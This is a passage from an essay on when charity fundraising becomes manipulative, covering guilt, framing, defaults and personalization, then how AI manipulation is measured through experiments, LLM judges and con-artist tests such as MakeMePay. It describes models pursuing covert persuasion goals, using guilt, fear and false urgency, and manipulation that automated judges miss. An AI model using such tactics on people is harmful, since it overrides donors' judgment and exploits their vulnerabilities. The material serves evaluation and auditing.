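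The process-based definition is less clear about this appeal. Grief is neither a cognitive bias nor a mental shortcut, and the charity has misrepresented nothing, so the appeal may not meet the second condition even if it meets the third. El-Sayed and colleagues treat timing and mental health as circumstances that can make people easier to persuade, but they exclude exploitation (unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances) from their work as a separate form of influence. A developer who relied only on their definition could therefore miss the appeal that donors would probably resent most.

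Whether the statement about similar donors is manipulative depends partly on the number the charity picks. An unusually large gift, such as the $300 in Shang and Croson's experiment, can give people a false idea of what is normal. But even a typical figure might be manipulative. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that people can exploit the tendency to follow the crowd without deceiving anyone, and El-Sayed and colleagues list pressure to conform as a manipulative strategy. A charity that states the median gift once and adds that any amount is welcome informs donors while putting little pressure on them.

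### When emotion is a fitting response

Whether the photograph of a hungry child is manipulative depends on how one views emotion. Sadness is a fitting response to a hungry child, and a person who felt nothing would be missing something important about the situation. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good decisions take relevant emotions into account, and Noggle considers an emotion faulty only if it doesn't suit the situation. Someone who thinks emotion undermines reason, however, would suspect any picture that makes a donor sad.

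This defends many emotional appeals, but not all. An emotion can fit one thing and influence a decision about another. Grief fits the death of a parent, but it is not a reason to give to a donkey sanctuary. An emotion can also come with a false belief. Sympathy for Rokia was fitting, but her letter misled people about where their money would go.

It is harder to say how strong the emotion should be. In the experiment by Small and colleagues, people gave less to Rokia after a lesson about the bias. The lesson may have corrected an overreaction. It is also possible that people feel far too little when they read about millions of hungry people, and that a photograph brings their feelings closer to what the facts warrant. The experiment can't settle this, because the amount people gave doesn't show how much they should have given.

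The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously wrong. Whether a guilt appeal manipulates a rich donor may therefore depend on whether it is wrong for rich people not to give, which philosophers dispute. The case is clearer for donors who gave last week or can't afford to give, because a charity that tries to make them feel guilty is trying to produce an emotion that doesn't fit their situation.

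A charity can defend sending a donor a photograph of a child if it does not mislead the donor about the child or the money. This holds even if the charity chose the photograph because the donor has responded to pictures before, as long as that history shows that they care about individual children. If it shows that they give on impulse and regret it later, the charity is using a weakness.

### Why unavoidable framing is not an excuse

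A charity has to choose which facts to put first, which child to show and what amounts to suggest. Doctors similarly have to choose whether to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. Some defenders of nudges argue that since every choice has to be framed somehow, choosing the framing deliberately can't be manipulative.

The encyclopedia argues that people's inability to escape accidental influences does not justify using such influences on purpose. It compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. That does not entitle Jones, who is on his way to a job interview, to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

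The comparison shows only that deliberate framing can be wrong. Jones's shove is wrong because it harms his rival, but many ways of framing an appeal harm nobody, and a charity still needs some way to choose among those. Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden, and whether they exploit people's vulnerabilities or help correct them. Nutrition labels inform people openly. Putting healthy food at eye level works partly because customers don't notice the placement, so Susser and colleagues find it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

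This standard might cost a charity money. Printing the statistics beside Rokia's story would help donors see it in proportion, but in Small and colleagues' experiment it also reduced gifts. A charity that leaves out the statistics for that reason can't say that it had to frame the appeal somehow, because it rejected a more informative option. A charity could also leave both the single and monthly gift boxes empty.

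### What personalization adds

El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalization itself. Arguments for flying less are more useful to someone who wants to reduce their carbon footprint than to someone who never flies, and fitting reasons to the person can be part of good rational persuasion. But knowledge about a person can also make manipulation more effective, for example by helping a manipulator direct frightening messages at someone anxious. *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, lists personalization and opacity among the "aggravating factors" that can make manipulation more effective, more harmful or harder to avoid.

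Personalization also makes an appeal's influence harder to see. Anyone can learn that charities often show a single child, and can allow for it. It is much harder for donors to allow for an appeal chosen to suit a weakness they may not know they have, and may not know the charity has found. Donors also see only their own messages, so they can't tell how a neighbor's differed, whereas thousands of people who receive a standard mailing can compare notes or complain about the same sentence. Even if every word of a personal message is true, the donor may not know why the charity sent it to them.

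The hidden-influence account has trouble with guilt trips, but it is most convincing for targeted advertising. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure, anxious or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If an advertiser did use it, a teenager might see an ordinary advertisement and have no way of knowing why it appeared at that moment.

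A general notice that a charity personalizes its appeals does little to solve this. Susser and colleagues argue that people also need to know who is trying to influence them and how.

A charity can check for hidden influence by asking whether it would be willing to tell the donor why they received an appeal. It could easily write, "We sent you these figures because you asked about our results." It would be much less willing to write, "We contacted you this week because our software inferred that your mother had died." The check catches the misuse of private knowledge but misses open pressure, since Mike would happily explain to Janice why he was making her feel guilty.

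A charity may not know why its software chose a particular appeal. If the software tries many messages and keeps whichever raise the most, it may start using people's grief without anyone planning it. Philosophers disagree about whether software without intentions can manipulate people. Some say manipulation requires intent, some say it does not, and others say software can manipulate only in a looser sense.

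Under Klenk's definition, the charity can be responsible for manipulation. If its staff give a model each donor's data, tell it to raise as much as possible, and do not care how, they have already shown the indifference that makes influence manipulative.

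## Whether a good cause excuses exploiting a bias

A charity that exploits a bias may defend itself by pointing to the good its donations do. The charity could be claiming that a good goal keeps the appeal from being manipulative, or that the appeal is manipulative but justified. These claims need different arguments, and only the second is very plausible.

A good cause does not change how a pre-ticked box works on a donor. In the fall of 2020, eight American political campaigns set their donation pages so that every gift would repeat each week unless the donor unticked a box. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) compares them with eight campaigns that did not do this, and estimates that the weekly box raised $43.5 million. It also led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds, which suggests that some donors had not noticed it. A donor who misses such a box makes the same mistake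 whether the money pays for campaign ads or mosquito nets, though the goal affects how much good or harm follows.

The best-known defense of nudges doesn't help the charity much either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, defend nudges that leave every option open and make people better off by their own standards. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do the Ends of Nudge Policy Justify the Means?*, Sunstein compares this to a GPS, which suggests a route the driver can ignore, and contrasts it with steering people to a destination they did not choose. But charities nudge people for someone else's benefit, as Hobbs (2017) points out in *Nudging Charitable Giving*. Unless a donor already wants to give more, the charity is choosing the destination and has to justify that choice by what the gift does for others.

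### What the good of a gift can justify

The simplest argument for exploiting a bias in a good cause is that saving lives matters more than why people give. Hobbs discusses a choice that the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg poses: either someone's hunger and disease are relieved without anybody acting from good motives, or a well-meaning person tries hard to help and fails. Lichtenberg would choose to relieve the suffering, and so would nearly everyone.

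Hobbs replies that fundraising involves more than one choice. After one gift helps one person, many others are still hungry, and donors' attitudes affect whether they give again or press their governments to act. A nudge that gets money without making anyone think about poverty does nothing to strengthen those attitudes. This is a reasonable worry, but it is a prediction about behavior. Hobbs cites evidence that ordinary appeals change attitudes, not that nudged donors end up doing less for the poor than they otherwise would.

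Lichtenberg's choice also leaves out the main objection to manipulation. People who complain about a hidden box usually object to what the charity did to the donor, not to the donor's motives. Someone could agree that motives matter less than hunger and still think the charity had no right to use the box.

Whether a charity has the right to exploit a donor's bias may depend on what the donor owes. Ruehle, Engelen and Archer (2021), in an article also called *Nudging Charitable Giving*, distinguish three cases. A perfect duty, such as repaying a debt, leaves no choice about whether to do it. An imperfect duty, such as being generous, leaves people some choice about when, how and whom to help. Other good acts go beyond duty. Ruehle and colleagues argue that nudges are permissible for perfect duties even when they violate autonomy, and can be the best available strategy for imperfect ones.

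If giving to save a life were a perfect duty, a charity that exploited a bias would take away only a choice the donor had no right to make. But few people think anyone has a strict duty to give £10 to one particular charity. If the duty is imperfect, the donor is entitled to choose among good causes, and a charity that tricks someone who already gives generously elsewhere overrides that choice. The charity usually can't tell which donors have already done their share.

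Another argument for exploiting biases is that they will influence how people spend their money anyway. The National Christian Foundation, which manages charitable funds for American donors, has published an article arguing that if charities refuse to use behavioral techniques, people will spend more on jewelry, vacations and meals out. The article also raises the worry that the least effective charities may be the best at marketing. Charities that prevent malaria find emotional appeals especially hard, because they can't tell which children would otherwise have caught the disease and so can't photograph them. If scrupulous charities give up emotional techniques and others don't, donations may move to causes that do less good.

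This is a good reason for effective charities to compete hard, but not necessarily to exploit biases. In White and colleagues' experiment, a written message raised gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation, which suggests that an effective charity can win money by informing people. Nearly every fundraiser believes in the cause, and many have no good evidence of how much it achieves, so a rule that lets effective charities exploit biases would in practice let almost all charities do it.

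A charity might also say that its donors are glad they gave. In *Behavioural Public Policies and Charitable Giving*, Bovens (2018) considers an Oxfam donation page that offered three amounts and a box for entering another. People tend to avoid extremes, so many of them choose the middle amount. That amount is, according to Bovens, well above what most would otherwise give, but nobody asks for the money back.

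Bovens offers two explanations for why donors might approve afterward. Some may have already wanted to give more, like smokers who want to quit and welcome any help. The page helps them do what they wanted, so Bovens sees no violation of their autonomy. Others may not have wanted to give more. They look back at a surprisingly large gift, don't recognize that the layout caused it, and conclude that they must be generous people. They may well become more generous, but Bovens calls this "hardly a model of autonomous agency." So a donor's approval helps justify the charity's method only if the donor wanted to give more before seeing the appeal.

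Many people fail to act on moral beliefs they already hold, and some philosophers think nudges can help close that gap. In *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, Ivanković and Kudlek (2025) defend nudges toward moral behavior, but say they must be easy to resist, must not obscure the moral reasons for acting, and should save people mental effort. Oxfam's three amounts probably meet these conditions, since anyone can type in a different sum. An easily missed weekly box fails the first condition, because people can't resist a nudge they haven't seen.

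### When pressure pays

Many fundraisers would say that honesty and raising money don't really conflict, because donors who feel pressured soon leave. They would be right if, for example, an honest appeal brought in £10 a year from each donor and kept 60% of donors each year, while a pressured appeal brought in £12 and kept 50%. Over time, the honest appeal would raise £25 per donor recruited, and the pressured appeal £24.

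If a donor gives g each year and a share r of donors stays from one year to the next, the expected total per donor is:

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

The honest appeal is worth 10 / (1 − 0.6) = £25 per donor, and the pressured appeal is worth 12 / (1 − 0.5) = £24. The honest appeal raises only £1 more, and this advantage takes a long time to appear. The table gives the total raised per donor by the end of each year.

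| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | £10.00 | £16.00 | £19.60 | £23.06 | £23.83 | £25.00 |
| Pressured appeal | £12.00 | £18.00 | £21.00 | £23.25 | £23.63 | £24.00 |

The pressured appeal stays ahead for five years. A charity that ran a careful experiment for three years would conclude that pressure works, and so would software that learned from each month's gifts. The calculation also treats a pound in six years as worth as much as a pound today. If the charity discounts future money by 10% a year, both appeals are worth exactly £22. If it needs the money more urgently than that, as in a famine, the pressured appeal is worth more.

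Reminder emails offer a parallel. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018) reports a field experiment in which a charity's reminders increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from its mailing list. According to a press article reposted by The Living Library about an early version of the study, the researchers concluded that the lost subscribers cost the charity, a Danish anti-poverty group, more than the extra gifts brought in. The charity would have seen the extra donations at once but not most of the cost, which was in gifts it never received.

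If the pressured appeal brings in £14 a year instead of £12 and still keeps half of the donors, it is worth £28 per donor, £3 more than the honest appeal. Self-interest then no longer gives the charity a reason to be honest, so any remaining objection to the pressured appeal has to concern someone other than the charity.

Other charities may lose out. In May 2015, Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old who was Britain's longest-serving poppy seller, took her own life. Newspapers blamed charities that had bombarded her with letters, though the coroner found no such link. *Fundraising Ethics* (MacQuillin and Sargeant, 2018) describes the inquiry and reforms that followed. The inquiry concluded that she had probably received about 3,000 requests for money in the previous year, roughly eight a day. About a quarter of the organizations she supported appeared to have passed on her details. The scandal led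 to a new regulator and a service that lets people opt out of appeals. Sargeant estimated that the reforms, in their original form, could have cost charities a fifth of their voluntary income. They also applied to charities that had never written to Cooke.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose there are ten charities, and each gains £3 per donor by using pressure but makes donors warier of charities in general, which costs the other nine £4 between them. Each charity raises £3 more by using pressure, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each also loses £4 because of the others' appeals, so they all end up £1 worse off than if none had.

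This partly answers the charity that says it must use pressure because its rivals do. It may be right about its own income, but that is a better argument for a rule that binds every charity than for using pressure too. Where no such rule exists, a charity that gives up £3 per donor by holding back has less to spend on its beneficiaries.

The £4 figure is invented, and the real loss may be smaller. Posner and colleagues found little evidence that donors to campaigns with the weekly box cut back on their other gifts before the election. But they followed donors for only about three months, and political supporters may be more forgiving than other donors.

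The same campaigns do show how pressure can escalate. Their pre-ticked boxes made gifts monthly in the summer of 2020 and weekly by the fall. Donors who had already started a series of weekly gifts seem to have learned from it, and within four weeks the box no longer had a detectable effect on them. A fundraiser whose technique is losing its effect has a reason to look for a stronger one or for people who haven't seen it before. Language models make this easier because they can write new variations at almost no cost.

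Pressure may also take the most from people who can least afford to give. The weekly box had a larger effect on people who gave less than $200 over the election cycle. Small donors are not necessarily poor, and Posner and colleagues found no clear link with income, but they had to estimate income from zip codes. MacQuillin and Sargeant describe stronger evidence from the press investigations of 2015, which suggested that fundraisers had aggressively targeted people with dementia. The £28 is an average, so the donors behind it could include a pensioner who gives money needed for heating. It also leaves out people who refuse and feel bad about it, who bore most of the harm in DellaVigna and colleagues' door-to-door study.

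Suppose, finally, that none of this happens. The charity contacts only people who can easily afford to give, trust doesn't fall, and nobody minds refusing. Suppose also that £3,000 saves a life, and that pressuring a thousand donors therefore saves one more person than the honest appeal would. Someone who judges actions only by their results has no objection left, unless the money would otherwise have gone to something equally good. Someone who thinks donors have a right to make up their own minds still objects, but probably also thinks that rights can give way when enough is at stake.

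Most charities don't have to take the disagreement that far, because they have another way to raise the money. If 120 new donors each gave £25 in response to the honest appeal, that would also bring in £3,000. Finding new donors costs money, and a charity in an emergency may not have time. But a charity that hasn't tried to find them can hardly claim that it had to manipulate people to save a life.

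### Donors' rights and beneficiaries' needs

MacQuillin and Sargeant argue that fundraising ethics has largely ignored the people charities exist to help. They identify three older approaches, which judge fundraising by whether it protects public trust, puts the donor's wishes first, or makes giving meaningful to the donor. They propose that fundraising is ethical when it balances fundraisers' duty to ask on behalf of beneficiaries with the relevant rights of donors.

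MacQuillin and Sargeant test the theories on guilt. All three older approaches would probably forbid making donors feel guilty, because guilt damages trust, goes against donors' interests or takes the meaning out of a gift. The balancing view might allow some guilt if the money does enough good, particularly in an emergency. MacQuillin and Sargeant stress that this doesn't permit every tactic that raises more money, and they expect the balance to favor the donor in most cases.

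MacQuillin and Sargeant are right that a charity can wrong its beneficiaries by being too timid to ask. It is less clear what fundraisers should weigh against the beneficiaries' needs. MacQuillin's original version, quoted in Civil Society (2016), named only one right, the right not to face "undue pressure to donate." The 2018 version leaves room for others, such as protection from unreasonable intrusions into privacy. Neither version gives a way to compare an hour of a donor's guilt with a week of a child's meals, and MacQuillin and Sargeant leave the weighting to further research. MacQuillin's later review, *Normative fundraising ethics* (2023), identifies 14 ethical theories in the literature, so fundraisers are far from agreeing on one.

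The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's article *Do fundraisers have a duty to their beneficiaries?* argues that everyone already accepts some limits on putting donors first, such as the rule that no charity should let donors direct a gift to their own benefit. But that rule concerns what donors may do with money they have given, so it has little bearing on what a charity may do to get the money. Beneficiaries may have a claim on the charity's best efforts without having a claim on money that people haven't given.

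In *Why focusing more on the public is good for fundraising*, Stephen Service, then policy manager at the UK's Fundraising Regulator, argues that ethical fundraising serves both donors and beneficiaries. This is true if the pressured appeal is worth £24 but false if it is worth £28, so it depends on facts that most charities have never measured.

It also matters who weighs donors' interests against beneficiaries'. MacQuillin and Sargeant want fundraisers to take back responsibility for their code of practice from the regulator, partly because they fear it will listen to donors more than to beneficiaries. Service replies that the regulator was created because of a lack of independence. Both worries are fair, because beneficiaries rarely take part in these decisions, and the fundraisers who would represent them have income targets to meet.

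### Three tests a charity could apply

A charity that can't settle these arguments could still apply a practical test, such as asking whether the appeal would still persuade the donor if its technique were explained, whether the donor would endorse the gift a month later, or whether the charity would accept the same technique from a cause it opposes.

Thaler and Sunstein say a government must be able and willing to defend its nudges in public. Hobbs notes that this is weaker than the condition they took from the philosopher John Rawls, which requires that the public actually know the principles. A charity could be willing to defend a pre-ticked box at a conference and still rely on donors not to notice it. The test would be stricter if the charity had to explain, next to the box, why it is pre-ticked.

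Even then, it is hard to say how much explanation is enough. Bovens describes Kiva, a website that in 2018 invited people to fund a loan to a particular farmer and showed how close the loan was to its target. In most cases, Kiva's local partner had already paid the farmer, which readers could learn only by clicking twice. Bovens can't decide whether this is deceptive, since a thoughtful person might guess that farmers don't wait for online funding before planting.

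The test misses open pressure such as Mike's guilt trip, and acceptable appeals can fail it. "We show you this child because a photograph raises more money than a table" is true of many decent appeals, but it could make a reader cynical enough to give nothing. Gifts to Rokia fell after a similar explanation.

**Endorsing the gift later.** A month gives people time to calm down and look at their bank statement. But they may approve only because they have made sense of a gift the charity engineered, as Bovens's second explanation suggests. They may also not know they gave, so a low refund rate is poor evidence that they approve. In the campaigns Posner and colleagues studied, the extra refunds came to less than 7% of the money the weekly box raised. In a small pilot study, about half the people who faced a similar box did not notice it had made them buy something.

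Bergram, Ouaazki and colleagues tried a short version of this test in *Combining Digital Nudges in a Charity Context* (2024). They let 794 people in the UK donate up to 20p of their pay to the International Committee of the Red Cross. A plain page raised 8.7p on average. A page that preselected 20p, labeled it popular and hid the smaller amounts behind extra clicks raised 13.4p. On a seven-point scale of how manipulated people felt, the median was 3.33 for those who saw any of these nudges and 2.00 for those who saw the plain page.

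At the end of the study, the researchers reminded everyone of their gift and let them change it. Only 27 did, and people who had seen the nudges were no more likely to do so. By the endorsement test, pages that people found manipulative did as well as pages they didn't. But only minutes had passed, the sums were tiny, and keeping the gift was the easiest choice. On several of the pages that hid the smaller amounts, the people who felt most manipulated were those who had resisted giving the full 20p.

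A charity could make the test harder to pass by ending each monthly gift after the first payment unless the donor chooses to continue. Donors who do nothing would then stop giving, so a renewal would be better evidence that the donor wants to give. The charity could also ask some people how much they want to give this year before it sends any appeal. Their answers would be closer to what matters for Bovens, but people tend to overstate hypothetical gifts, so a pushy appeal might seem only to help them give what they said they wanted to. A good appeal can also fail the test, because a donor who gave for excellent reasons may regret it when their car breaks down.

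People find it hard to judge a technique separately from its purpose. *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) found that people's support for nudges depended on whether the examples fitted their politics. The difference disappeared without partisan cues. Experienced policymakers had the same bias, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Don't Nudge My Politics*. A fundraiser who believes in the cause probably finds it no easier to be impartial, so it is useful to ask whether they would accept the same letter from a political party they hate.

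Pre-ticked boxes show both the value and the limits of this test. All eight campaigns that adopted the weekly box were Republican, and a Democrat might see it as typical of the other side. But EFF's *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021) found that the Democrats' congressional campaign committee also preselected a monthly gift, though in larger and clearer wording. Anyone who condemns only one of these boxes has to explain why the other is acceptable, and the clearer wording is a real difference. But people who are used to both sides escalating may accept a bad technique from either, and then the test doesn't rule it out.

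We may also reject an honest appeal from a cause we oppose because we don't want it to succeed. To avoid that mistake, we have to judge the technique and ignore the effects of the donations. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether an appeal is manipulative, since the goal should make little difference to that question. We can't use it to decide whether saving a life justifies a manipulative appeal, because it excludes the value of saving that life.

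## How manipulation by a model is measured

A fundraiser can read a letter to judge whether it manipulates donors, but a chatbot may write thousands of different messages a week. Researchers measure a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses observable manipulative cues, such as guilt appeals or false urgency. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behavior compared with a control group.

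Propensity is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy alone is a poor measure of manipulation, because telling donors truthfully what a gift achieves can raise a lot of money without manipulating them, and a chatbot that tries to frighten every donor might raise nothing.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, personal finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a policy, split an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or choose between two invented dietary supplements, depending on the subject.

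Some participants then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one group, the researchers also told it to use manipulative cues. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read static cards that also argued for one side, so the experiments compare a persuasive chat with persuasive reading. Afterward, everyone gave their view again and decided whether to take each of two further steps, one of which involved money.

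The researchers looked for eight cues, drawn from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues on process harm:

- **Appeals to guilt** make people feel they have done wrong, or would do wrong by failing to act.
- **Appeals to fear** exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones.
- **Othering and maligning** sets up an outside group and blames or disparages it.
- **Doubt in one's environment** undermines trust in the people and institutions around someone, such as the news media.
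- **Doubt in one's perception** undermines trust in a person's own memory or judgment.
- **False promises** offer a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- **Social conformity pressure** pushes people to follow a group's norms.
- **False urgency or scarcity** hurries people with a time limit or a supposed shortage.

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health experiments, because they had checked their counting method only on policy conversations.

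Cues in 8.8% of replies can still affect many people. If cues were spread randomly across replies, someone who received five replies would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one cue. The true figure is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations. A charity that tells a chatbot only to raise as much money as possible also gives it a one-sided goal, though donors usually know that a charity wants their money.

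Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to simulated people. It used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only the goal, and 1.9% when asked to help the person reach a decision. The first two rates are more than twice those in conversations with real people, so a charity that tests its chatbot on simulated donors may overestimate how often it uses these cues with real ones.

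### The donation measure

At the end of the policy experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus, in steps of 10%, to support a non-profit that campaigned for the side they now favored. The bonus was $3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India. The researchers had invented the non-profits and barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the organizations up.

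The table combines the results from all three countries. The percentages for switching sides include only people who began on the side that the chat or cards argued against.

| | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Static cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 175 of 1,193 (14.7%) | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) |

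The model used cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but only one more person donated. None of the differences in donation rates is statistically significant. The 2.6-point gap between the manipulative chat and the cards has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 5.3 points, so the chats may well have raised giving a little. The gap between the two kinds of chat could be almost 3 points in either direction.

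In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate also made no significant difference to beliefs or petitions. It did affect beliefs on other subjects. In the health experiments, 55% of those who began on the other side switched when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. But the instruction did not significantly change what people did with their money in any of the three subjects.

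The donation measure also mixes persuasion with generosity. Participants could donate only to the side they ended up on, and a donation counted only if the model had argued for that side. If a quarter of the people on the model's side always donate, a chat that raises the share of participants on that side from 50% to 60% also raises the share who make a counted donation from 12.5% to 15%, even though nobody has become more generous. The increase in the experiment was about this size. A charity that feeds children faces a different problem, since most people already agree with its cause.

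People in the three countries donated at significantly different rates, and Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. But the comparison pools the chats with the cards, so it shows that the countries differ in how readily people donate in such a study. It doesn't show whether the AI's effect differs.

People were less likely to change their minds when the model's cues included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the cues included maligning or casting doubt on the person's environment. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating. The researchers did not assign cues at random, so the model may have used guilt and fear on people who were already resisting, as human persuaders may do.

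King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behavior in these controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behavior outside them. Google DeepMind has released the materials for this kind of study, so others could run one with a real charity.

### The judge and its errors

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, giving it examples of each cue and having it label the replies. To check the model's labels, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, outside experts and their own team, covering 499 replies.

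On clear examples labeled by experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters confirmed 69.9% of the cues it reported.

People also disagree about borderline cases. On a small sample, experts agreed little with the judge (0.15) and even less with ordinary raters (−0.046), on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Neither a person nor a machine can judge a cue very accurately when experts and other readers define it differently.

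These errors affect the exact rates more than the comparison. If 30% of the flagged replies were false alarms in both groups, the rates would fall from 30.3% and 8.8% to about 21% and 6%, and the model would still use over three times as many cues when told to. Missed manipulation is harder to estimate because the harder set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it provides little evidence about subtle manipulation that version missed.

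A judge can't detect some manipulation from the text alone. If a message says "the matching offer ends at midnight," the judge can't tell whether that is true, so it may flag an honest deadline or pass a false one. It also can't tell whether a statistic is invented. An invented statistic falls under the eight cues only when it forms part of one, such as an exaggerated danger.

A chatbot can also mislead by stating true facts while leaving out others that matter, for example by mentioning only an unusually large gift. In the DeepMind experiments, the chats and the cards were one-sided by design, yet none of the eight cues covers this kind of omission.

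A judge that receives only the message can just as easily miss the use of timing and private data. To see what is wrong with a letter timed to a donor's bereavement, the judge would need to know the date of the death, what the software had inferred, and why it selected that week. The charity has this information in its own records.

### Tests with an AI donor

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use another model as the donor. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the model being tested plays a con artist who tries to get money from a "mark", a second model with an imaginary $100. OpenAI ran the test on its o1 model in 2024. According to Sherwood News, the mark paid about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterward.

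In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI has since moved persuasion out of the framework it uses to track severe risks. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Google DeepMind still has a harmful manipulation category in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

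It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs MakeMePay. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not cover persuasion, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses. Other researchers use the test. The UK AI Security Institute hosts a version, *Make Me Pay*, that works with any developer's models, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares six models by average donation.

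The most informative recent results come from *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which ran MakeMePay and eight other automated tests on the same 15 models. In its version of MakeMePay, each model had 250 conversations of up to ten rounds with GPT-4.1 mini as the mark, and its score was the average number of dollars it received.

On MakeMePay, two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, refused to play the con artist in nearly every conversation. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so both models look unpersuasive. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five tests of rational persuasion. A low MakeMePay score can therefore mean either that a model can't get money out of people or that it refuses to try.

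Another of the tests asks models to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time instead of supporting it. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the other model 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A charity's chatbot that refuses to play a con artist could still do harm when given an innocent-sounding instruction to raise money.

The nine tests also ranked the models differently for persuasiveness. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25. For the five most advanced models, it was zero. That zero is a rough estimate because it comes from so few models, but it gives a charity little reason to choose a chatbot by its score on any one test.

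MakeMePay has other weaknesses as a guide to fundraising. It counts every dollar, whether the con artist lied or made an honest case, so it measures efficacy but does not measure the use of manipulative cues. The mark has no money to lose, no favorite charity and no chance to regret the gift.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) put people in the mark's place, but the money was still imaginary. Each person had $100 and was told not to give it away easily. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) instead has models guess how much people gave in the PersuasionForGood dialogues from the persuader's messages alone. A model that guessed accurately could help a charity screen drafts, but it would give high-pressure messages high scores wherever pressure had worked.

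### An audit a charity could run

A charity could learn more by testing its own chatbot on its own donors. It would need to measure cues, false claims, gifts and regret together, because any one of them alone can be misleading.

The charity should randomly assign people to three groups. One is offered a conversation with the chatbot, another gets the charity's best plain appeal, and the third gets no appeal during the test. The main comparison is between the chatbot and the plain appeal, which the charity would send if it had no chatbot. The charity should count everyone in each group, including people who ignored the message. It should not tell a chatbot to manipulate real donors, but it could add a fourth group whose chatbot is told to avoid the eight cues. If that chatbot raises as much as the first, the charity can drop the cues without losing donations.

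Researchers can measure manipulation by counting the messages that contain manipulative cues. A model can judge every message, but people should also read random samples of the flagged and unflagged messages, without knowing which are which. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 messages, and readers confirm 70% of the flagged sample and find cues in 2% of the unflagged sample. Then about 350 of the flagged messages and 190 of the others contain cues, for an estimated total of 540, or 5.4% of all messages. The model would have missed over a third of these.

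Staff should compare each factual claim with the charity's records, including claims about deadlines and matching gifts. To catch selective use of facts, they could list in advance what a donor most needs to know, such as how uncertain a cost estimate is, and count how often the chatbot leaves it out. They should also look at what data the chatbot had about each donor and why it contacted them that day.

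To measure regret, someone outside the fundraising team should ask people in every group, a month after the appeal, whether they are glad of what they gave and how they feel about being asked. The survey should include people who refused, since an appeal can harm them too. The charity could then explain how it chose the appeal and ask again, because donors can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about.

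Some donors will regret giving after any appeal, so regret has to be compared between groups. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people give after the plain appeal and 5% of them regret it, while 400 of 10,000 give after the chatbot's appeal and 10% regret it. The chatbot's appeal has produced 25 more gifts that donors regret (40 instead of 15) and 75 more that they are happy with. A charity needs both the total number of gifts and the share regretted to see this.

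The next table gives the likely meaning of each pattern. Every entry compares the chatbot with the plain appeal. "Cues or false claims" includes misleading omissions.

| More gifts? | More cues or false claims? | More regret? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The chatbot probably persuades fairly. Check its timing and use of data, then keep it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The text checks have missed something, such as timing, private data or sheer persistence. Pause and read the regretted conversations. |
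| Yes | Yes | No | Donors may not have noticed the problem. Remove the cues and errors, then test again. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | This is the strongest sign of harmful manipulation. Stop using the chatbot. |
| No | No | No | The chatbot adds nothing detectable. Use the cheaper appeal. |
| No | No | Yes | People dislike the approach, and it raises no more money. Stop. |
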